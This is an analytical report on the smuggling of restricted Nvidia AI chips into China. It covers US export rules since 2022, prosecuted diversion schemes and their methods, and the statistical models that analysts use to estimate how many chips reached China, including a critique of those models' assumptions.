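# AI chip smuggling to China: estimates of its scale and the limits of US enforcement

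## What the export rules forbid and how restricted chips reach China

AI chip smuggling is the physical movement of restricted, American-designed processors into China in violation of US export rules. Since October 2022 sellers have needed a licence for such exports, and for most of that time US officials' default was to refuse one. Nobody has counted the chips that get through. Published estimates for 2024 alone range from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand, extrapolated from a small number of indictments, press investigations and Chinese sales listings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency within the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues the licences and investigates violations.

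### Chips and servers

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. According to SIA (2025), the trade association of the US chip industry, the processing logic is often surrounded by high-bandwidth memory, which keeps it supplied with data, and network connectors. A server maker then mounts the chips in a server, usually eight at a time, alongside power chips and other cheaper parts. Restricted chips mostly travel in these servers, so a smuggler typically moves a heavy box with a serial number, worth a few hundred thousand dollars.

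Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that Chinese developers have wanted most. Its A100 came first, followed by the H100 and H200 of the "Hopper" generation and the B200 and B300 of the "Blackwell" generation. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) explain that Nvidia's chips outperform Chinese ones, are available in larger numbers and run more mature software. By 2025, only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips. Demand for Nvidia's chips may be weaker now. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) judged that Chinese chips already dominated the country's market by August 2026.

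### The rules since 2022

The controls of October 2022 covered all chips above certain technical limits, including the A100. An A100 in China is weak evidence of smuggling on its own, since Chinese firms could have stockpiled it before the ban. An H100 is stronger evidence because Nvidia launched it only in March 2023. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened and broadened the limits, which then covered the slightly slowed versions that Nvidia had been selling to Chinese customers in the meantime.

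Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the new limits. China bought almost $18 billion worth, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too, and this legal supply stopped. The US reversed that decision in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

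The next loosening covered a more powerful chip, the H200. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 qualifies with a score a little under 16,000, but Blackwell chips such as the B200 score far above the limit. The rule also caps memory bandwidth and sets heavy conditions: shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has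 shipped to US customers, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen whoever uses the chips remotely.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China. Applications to send an H200 to China through a third country still face a presumption of denial, and shipping one that way without a licence remains illegal, as it was in 2023. The first legally exported H200s arrived in August 2026, in limited numbers, for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason.

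None of these rules restricted Chinese customers' use of chips that stay abroad. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network falls outside the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore, in most cases, lawfully rent H100s in a Malaysian data centre. This is called remote access, and it differs from smuggling because no chip enters China.

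The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the law on remote access on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, added up across linked sites. That is about 760 H100s, a small number by the standards of leading developers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks run, stays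 exempt. A provider that ignores the rule now breaks US export law, but its chips never enter China, and estimates of smuggling leave them out.

The same rule targets smuggling more directly by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries, meaning that chips sold to an apparently lawful buyer are redirected to China. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, would have covered these countries sooner, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it.

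Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter files reports. That exemption could be a weak point. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Whether such companies qualify for the exemption will depend on where BIS decides their ultimate parent is based.

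### From Nvidia to the Chinese buyer

Nvidia usually supplies the chips for a smuggled server, and a server maker builds the machine. The server may pass through a distributor. A front company, often in Southeast Asia, then poses as the final user, and a freight firm and a broker get the server to the customer in China.

Sellers should check where the machine is going each time it changes hands, but US law gives them little reason to check carefully. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only for a wilful violation, as Grunewald and Fist point out, so companies tend to do the minimum needed to avoid legal trouble. BIS can fine a company without proving that it knew about the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee urged the bureau to treat a failure to follow up on red flags as a knowing violation.

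Nvidia is well placed to collect data on where its chips go, but it often doesn't know because other companies build and sell the servers. It sometimes inspects servers in person. In 2024 the news site The Information described a broker, calling himself William, who arranged a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. According to the passage Epoch AI quotes, they came to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Even a strict inspection can show only where servers are that day, so it can't establish whether they will stay there.

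No court has tested William's story, but the price at least is plausible. It works out to about $50,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server cost, which matches another reported deal of roughly 2,000 chips for $103 million.

In the largest case so far, prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom the government calls a "fixer". The charging documents do not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) and others identify it as Supermicro. Prosecutors have not accused the company of wrongdoing.

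The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", which servers to order. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, while false records listed Company-1 as the end user.

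In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team audited the warehouse and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at dummies, non-working replicas of machines that had already left for China. A compliance team that relies on what the sales side and the customer choose to show it will struggle to detect smuggling when, as alleged here, both are involved.

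Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The government has valued the servers that went to China for only a few weeks of that period, from late April to mid-May 2025, at no less than $510 million. Press accounts often give $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, which is more than the indictment alleges. Prosecutors do allege that "most of the servers" went to China, and that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use such quantities. They have yet to prove this, but if it is right, the true figure is above $1.25 billion.

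Prosecutors have one conviction. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Under the plea, Sun must testify if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China.

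**Distributors and middlemen.** Some smuggled chips are first sold inside the United States, where a domestic sale needs no export licence. Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Houston, concerned this kind of route. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, partly paid for with more than $50 million wired from China.

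The $160 million includes attempted exports. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI lists only 1,776 chips as believed to have reached China, which at usual prices would be worth well under half that amount.

The government also charged two other men in the investigation, Benlin Yuan and Tom Gong, in late 2025. According to the complaint against Gong, straw purchasers told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Such a scheme looks like an ordinary domestic order to a distributor and a routine shipment with plausible paperwork to customs officers. The charges against Yuan and Gong were still allegations when the department announced them, whereas Hsu had pleaded guilty.

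Using a **front company** was the easiest way around the rules until November 2026, because the paperwork could be in order. In a Los Angeles case, EconoTimes reports, shipping documents named Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said that exports to neither country needed a licence at the time. The false statement concerned who would end up with the goods, which is hard to disprove without leaving the United States. Some fronts were still flimsy. In a case in Tampa, Florida, the supposed buyer of GPUs was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never completed a property deal.

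BIS can send its own staff to inspect a site, as it did at Company-1's warehouse in December 2025. Prosecutors say a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others the day before the visit using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto dummy servers. They say Sun then posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering officials' questions. Inspectors who match serial numbers against a list can miss such a swap. BIS also has few officers in the region to make these visits.

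Other cases at this link differ a good deal in size and strength:

- Singapore's authorities arrested three people in a fraud case over servers worth $390 million, which they suspected the three of diverting. The sum is the value of the suspect servers, and Grunewald and Fist, who cite the case, do not say how many reached China.
- In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over a route through Thailand. NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring to Smuggle AI* (2026) puts the equipment they sought to buy at millions of dollars, a small case by comparison.
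- In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips and alleged that 74 of them entered China.
- On 1 October 2026 the FBI's investigation of Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, led to an arrest. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, which Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, identifies as Malaysia and Singapore. An FBI official said that Lui allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

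The Taiwanese case gives figures for both servers bought and servers delivered, and the number delivered was a little over half the number bought. Adding up the headline values of these cases therefore gives a total made up mostly of purchases, not deliveries.

Once the servers are in China, US checks mostly end. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, and Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside the country. Brokers can therefore advertise. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25; the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Sellers told reporters that they worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Prices were not much higher than in the United States, and delivery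 took weeks rather than months, which suggests that the chips were not very scarce.

The largest figure from this end of the chain is from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached the Chinese market in about three months, while the H20 was banned. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. The B200, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell in China, was the most sought-after and most widely available chip.

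Some of these servers may well be the ones in the New York indictment, so adding the $1 billion and the $510 million could count them twice. The dates overlap, and the newspaper repeatedly named Supermicro among the brands on sale, but it also named Dell and Asus and did not give each brand's share.

Customers are the last people who could question a sale, and they have little reason to. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers were companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, the users the controls are meant to stop.

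C4ADS also used trade data to trace 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one server. C4ADS separately examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imports Nvidia hardware and was already under US scrutiny.

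Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, but this count does not show that little gets through, because the search covered only about six months of records and counted a chip only where a document named it. It would miss a university that bought "computing equipment" or rented time on somebody else's smuggled server. It would also miss private companies, which have no duty to publish their purchases and are likelier than public institutions to order 2,000 chips. The contracts do show that some public institutions were still buying restricted chips in early 2026, openly enough to put the model names in writing.

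## How analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips

Counting the chips named in documents, as C4ADS did, almost certainly gives too low a figure. The larger numbers in public debate come from models. An analyst takes the few figures that journalists or prosecutors have given, such as the number of sellers advertising banned chips, chooses a plausible range for every other input, and multiplies them together. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats this calculation many thousands of times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its range. The median is the middle result. The central 90 percent of results form the 90 percent interval, which the analyst thinks has a 90 percent probability of containing the true figure.

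In an early estimate, CNAS (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald guessed in October that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. Their evidence was little more than reports of a market in Shenzhen and a video of someone with four H100s. They also estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort could smuggle in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The low guess for 2023 still looks reasonable. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, Allen said he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, though industry sources told him that it was under way by early 2024.

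By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist had estimated a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, eleven times their earlier figure. Newspapers had found dozens of sellers in the meantime, and the two researchers built a model around those reports rather than an official count.

### Counting sellers

In the pathway that Grunewald and Fist consider most likely, many small vendors each bring in chips through shell companies abroad. The number of smuggled chips is then the number of vendors multiplied by the number of chips each one sells.

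For the vendors, they start from the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 online distributors and allow for roughly half or double that, which gives 38 to 150. For sales they use 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor per month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. With ranges this wide the natural midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the low end times the high end:

- vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- chips per vendor per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
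- chips per year: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000

The estimate depends far more on sales per vendor than on the number of vendors, because the high end of the sales range is 59 times its low end, compared with four times for the vendor count. The sales figure is also the weaker of the two. A tally of news reports made for the estimate put average sales at about 200 chips per vendor per year, and the estimate uses that average as the bottom of its range. If it were the midpoint, 75 vendors would have sold only about 15,000 chips.

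They go higher because reporters also documented single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few sellers of that size would account for more chips than dozens of small ones. They concede that reporters are more likely to hear about big deals. Allen offers some support for the higher figure. By his account, The Information's journalists spoke to eight separate networks in 2024, and each gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At about $50,000 a chip, that is at least 2,000 chips per network and 16,000 in all. Grunewald and Fist describe the same reporting more cautiously, as interviews with eight smugglers that turned up several large cases.

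The vendor count could also be wrong. Reporters reached only 25 of the 70 distributors, and some of the others may have had no chips to sell or may have been shopfronts run by the same seller. Counting only the 25 vendors, at 1,565 chips each, would give about 39,000 chips. But the vendor count could also be too low, because the biggest sellers may not advertise.

The other pathway involves fewer, larger operations. A real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders chips directly from a server maker or chip maker, keeps some of them running as cover and ships the rest to China. The model includes one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges (about 3.2 companies, 31,600 chips and 63 percent) gives about 63,000 diverted chips a year.

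These inputs are closer to guesses. The upper limit of ten companies assumes that Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam each have about ten cloud providers, and that at most a quarter of them take part. That list omits Malaysia, which features in several of the later cases. The upper limit on orders assumes that a smuggler would avoid buying enough chips to make the news.

Grunewald and Fist give a 75 percent chance that only small vendors mattered in 2024 and a 20 percent chance that both small vendors and cloud companies did. They give the remaining 5 percent to the possibility that this framework is wrong, and model that case with a wide range of outcomes. Including the cloud companies in a fifth of the draws probably explains most of the increase from 118,000 chips to the published median of about 140,000.

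The 90 percent interval runs from about 17,000 to 770,000 chips. With that median and interval, the chance that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled is only about 60 percent. The paper calls this "more likely than not" in one place, which is more accurate than its statement elsewhere that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000.

They also searched three Chinese websites (Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao) and found 132 listings for restricted chips, of which 57 were for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged around 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips.

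The match with the listings is weak evidence for the model. Only some listings on Baidu Tieba, and none elsewhere, gave stock figures, so the averages come from part of the sample. Some listings are probably fakes or counterfeits, and two brokers may advertise the same servers. The search also counted chips on offer in December 2024, not chips sold over the year. It isn't an independent test either, because its results had already helped to justify the model's vendor count. The paper treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

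Epoch AI adapted the vendor model for one half of its April 2026 estimate, the "resale side". It reports results in H100-equivalents, which express the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s. An A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B200 as about 2.5.

For 2024 the group kept the same vendor and sales ranges. For 2025 it widened the vendor range to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted sellers that year. It also allowed for much larger sellers during the H20 ban, with sales of up to about 40,000 chips a year. That is close to the annual rate of about 38,000 chips implied by the reported sales of one seller, Gate of the Era, during the ban.

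Grunewald and Fist draw one average sales figure and apply it to every vendor, so a high draw makes every vendor a large dealer. Epoch AI instead lets sales vary between vendors, while still allowing for good and bad years that affect them all, which narrows the range of estimates. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom a reporter could find, and scales up the total to include the rest. Its resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

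### Scaling up from known cases

For the other half of its estimate, Epoch AI tried to count chips diverted to China from other countries. It listed a dozen alleged cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 percent of that computing power. Megaspeed, a Singaporean importer, seemed to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had bought.

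Some of these chips may not have reached China, so the group discounts the total. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers from the Supermicro case, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then subtracts roughly another 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides the result by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, with a median of 25 percent.

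The sum is easy to do roughly by hand. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of Megaspeed's is 55,000, and the smaller cases add 30,000. That makes 191,000, and taking off 20 percent leaves about 150,000. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,500,000 |
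| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 60 percent | 250,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the rough version is close. Almost all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured. The report gives two different 90 percent intervals for that rate, 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The medians are practically the same, so the discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the estimate.

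The 25 percent detection rate comes from research on other offences. Studies estimate that about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Chip smuggling also leaves a trail of invoices and serial numbers, which makes it more like fraud than like smuggling hidden cargo. But a tax authority can audit people in its own country, whereas most of the evidence of chip smuggling is in Southeast Asia or China. Some cases from 2025 may also still be secret, because investigations take time.

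Dividing by a single detection rate can also mislead because large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones. If investigators have already caught the two biggest operations, they could have detected a much larger share of the smuggled chips than of the smugglers. Multiplying those two cases by four would then add several schemes the size of the Supermicro case that don't exist. The estimate could also be too low, since one undiscovered scheme of that size would add more chips than all the small cases combined.

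### How much the agreement is worth

Every smuggled chip is diverted from a lawful supply chain and then sold, so estimates based on diversion and on resale should agree. Their medians are close, at 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents respectively. Epoch AI averages the two estimates draw by draw, with more weight on diversion, and gets a combined median of 660,000 with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is above the midpoint of the two medians because both distributions have long upper tails, which pull the averages up.

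The same chips may well appear on both sides. Five of the listed cases do, and the Financial Times and Supermicro servers may overlap too. This causes no double counting, because the group averages the two sides instead of adding them, but it makes the sides less independent than they look.

Averaging the estimates from the two sides narrowed the interval, and the combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end on either side. Averaging independent draws from two distributions of these shapes gives almost exactly the published range, so Epoch AI appears to have treated the errors on the two sides as unrelated. A more cautious method would draw from one side or the other at random, which with equal weights gives an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. Epoch AI is "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. The combined distribution supports this, but the diversion side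 alone gives about a 20 percent chance of a lower figure.

The agreement between the two medians is only weak evidence that either is right, because the diversion estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. A rate of 50 percent would have put the diversion median nearer 300,000, and a rate of 10 percent well over a million.

Agreement between different research groups is even weaker evidence, because their estimates share inputs. The resale part of Epoch AI's estimate uses vendor ranges from Grunewald and Fist, who took them largely from one newspaper's count. The third public estimate, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adopts Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024. For 2025, Zakaria ran a new simulation and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the total for the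 two years to 452,000.

That estimate dates from spring 2026, because Zakaria used the Financial Times report of July 2025 and the news of the Supermicro charges of March 2026. Epoch AI's date of April 2025 must be a mistake. The Supermicro news alone moved the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000. Such a large jump from one case makes the fairly narrow interval for that year, 176,000 to 565,000, hard to believe.

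ChinaTalk also published a companion piece by Nick Corvino, who worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need. Corvino's total for all of China's computing power, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, matched Zakaria's. The match can't be used to test the smuggling estimate, because Corvino's total depends too heavily on how often the chips are in use. Corvino gets from a minimum of 558,000 to 2.8 million by assuming that they are in use only 20 percent of the time. At 25 percent, the total would fall by more than Zakaria's figure for smuggled chips.

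### Chips and computing power

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets, and uses Epoch AI's conversions of the other two estimates.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
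| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's median estimates of the number of smuggled chips are 24 percent higher than Grunewald and Fist's for 2024 and 30 percent higher for 2025. The gap widens to 54 percent in both years when measured in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes that about 83 percent of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while Grunewald and Fist assume about 67 percent, with a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were Blackwells, each counted as about two and a half H100s.

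There is fairly good evidence that many Blackwells were smuggled in 2025, since the Financial Times found them widely on sale and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s from April. A smaller inconsistency in ChinaTalk's total is that Zakaria counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100, although about a third of them were A100s in the original model. Using the converted figure of 103,000 H100 equivalents would reduce the total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

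The unit measures only a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, not its memory or software. An H20 therefore counts as 0.15 of an H100, though Zakaria considers it arguably the better chip for running trained models.

### Evidence from later in 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of smuggling during 2026. The newer work mostly concerns the figures for 2024 and 2025.

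Analysts can also use customs data as a check that doesn't require a vendor count or a detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 64,000 to 103,000 chips at the prices in known cases, which range from $31,000 to $50,000 per chip.

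That is well below Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips for the two years, but it covers only one route and only servers declared to Chinese customs. The gap may also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a Malaysian server sent lawfully through Hong Kong can appear in China's records of imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's records of exports to China.

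The vendor model also leaves out evidence from buyers' plans. Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. The plans don't show that the firms bought the chips, but they suggest that the firms expected to be able to obtain that many.

Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If that is right, Megaspeed's chips no longer count as diverted, and the rough calculation above falls from about 600,000 H100-equivalents to about 435,000.

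Two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than in all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. If the story is true and none of these chips are already on the list, the list includes at most 40 percent of smuggled chips, and the detection rate cannot be 80 percent. But the story depends on two unnamed people, and Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

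The 2025 figures may not hold for 2026. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in 2025 to the H20 ban, which made smuggling more attractive. It also suggests that the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling. Legal H200 sales could have reduced it further, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of these chips have entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales.

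## The dispute over how large the leakage is and how much it matters

People who argue about chip smuggling often conflate whether it happens, how many chips it moves, and whether it defeats the controls. They also confuse smuggling with other practices. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, lists smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access together as ways to evade or violate US rules. But remote access isn't smuggling, and it was mostly legal until November 2026.

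### Nvidia's changing position

Hardly anyone now denies that smuggling happens, but Nvidia denied it until recently. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) traces the denials to May of that year, when Nvidia was clashing with the AI developer Anthropic over export policy.

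By October 2026 Nvidia was instead arguing that the smuggling was small, calling it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava, an Israeli security firm, had just found 32 B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom. The find is fairly weak evidence of smuggling, because Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

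Huang went further on 1 December, in an 11-hour closed interview with two House committees. He began with a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted, according to a statement by the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later Huang told the Senate committee in public: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

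Huang argued that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". That fits most of the prosecuted cases but fits Megaspeed less well. Epoch AI notes reports that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia as well as from Aivres, a server maker, and Nvidia staff had inspected its sites.

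Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. This answered only part of the charge. The transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026) shows that Warren had also said Huang denied there was any evidence of smuggling when it was already front-page news. Those denials were wrong when he made them, because reporters had interviewed sellers and documented large deals in 2024.

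Whether they were lies depends on what Huang knew, which his testimony has not made clear. The House committee's Republican majority said he could not tell them how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling. At the Senate hearing, however, he said Nvidia had stopped because during inspections it "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". AP reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had given contradictory testimony the day before.

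Nvidia also points out that the government never formally warned it. Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that companies need a licence to supply, or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. But Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, so the company had at least an informal warning a month before it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

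### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

US officials have described the scale of smuggling mostly in dollars. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, which involved the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". At about $50,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 20,000 chips. The officials did not estimate the amount of undetected smuggling.

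Documents from buyers occasionally give firmer numbers. Chinese tax invoices show that the company Sharetronic sold about 300 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware report on a Bloomberg investigation. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than forty times the 56 that C4ADS found in public procurement records. Where the servers came from is unclear.

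Megaspeed is the best test of the larger estimates because two counts of its chips differ. The company, founded in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Bloomberg used customs data from those two countries to show that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs, a difference of about 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports.

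Diversion to China would explain the gap, but so would several innocent causes:

- **Storage.** Huang told senators that computers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Inspectors who visited only working data centres would have missed them.
- **Timing.** Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 alone. If Bloomberg's total includes that shipment and the inspections came earlier, this accounts for about a third of the gap.
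- **Double counting.** A server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records.
- **Onward sale.** Megaspeed could have sold servers to another company in the region.

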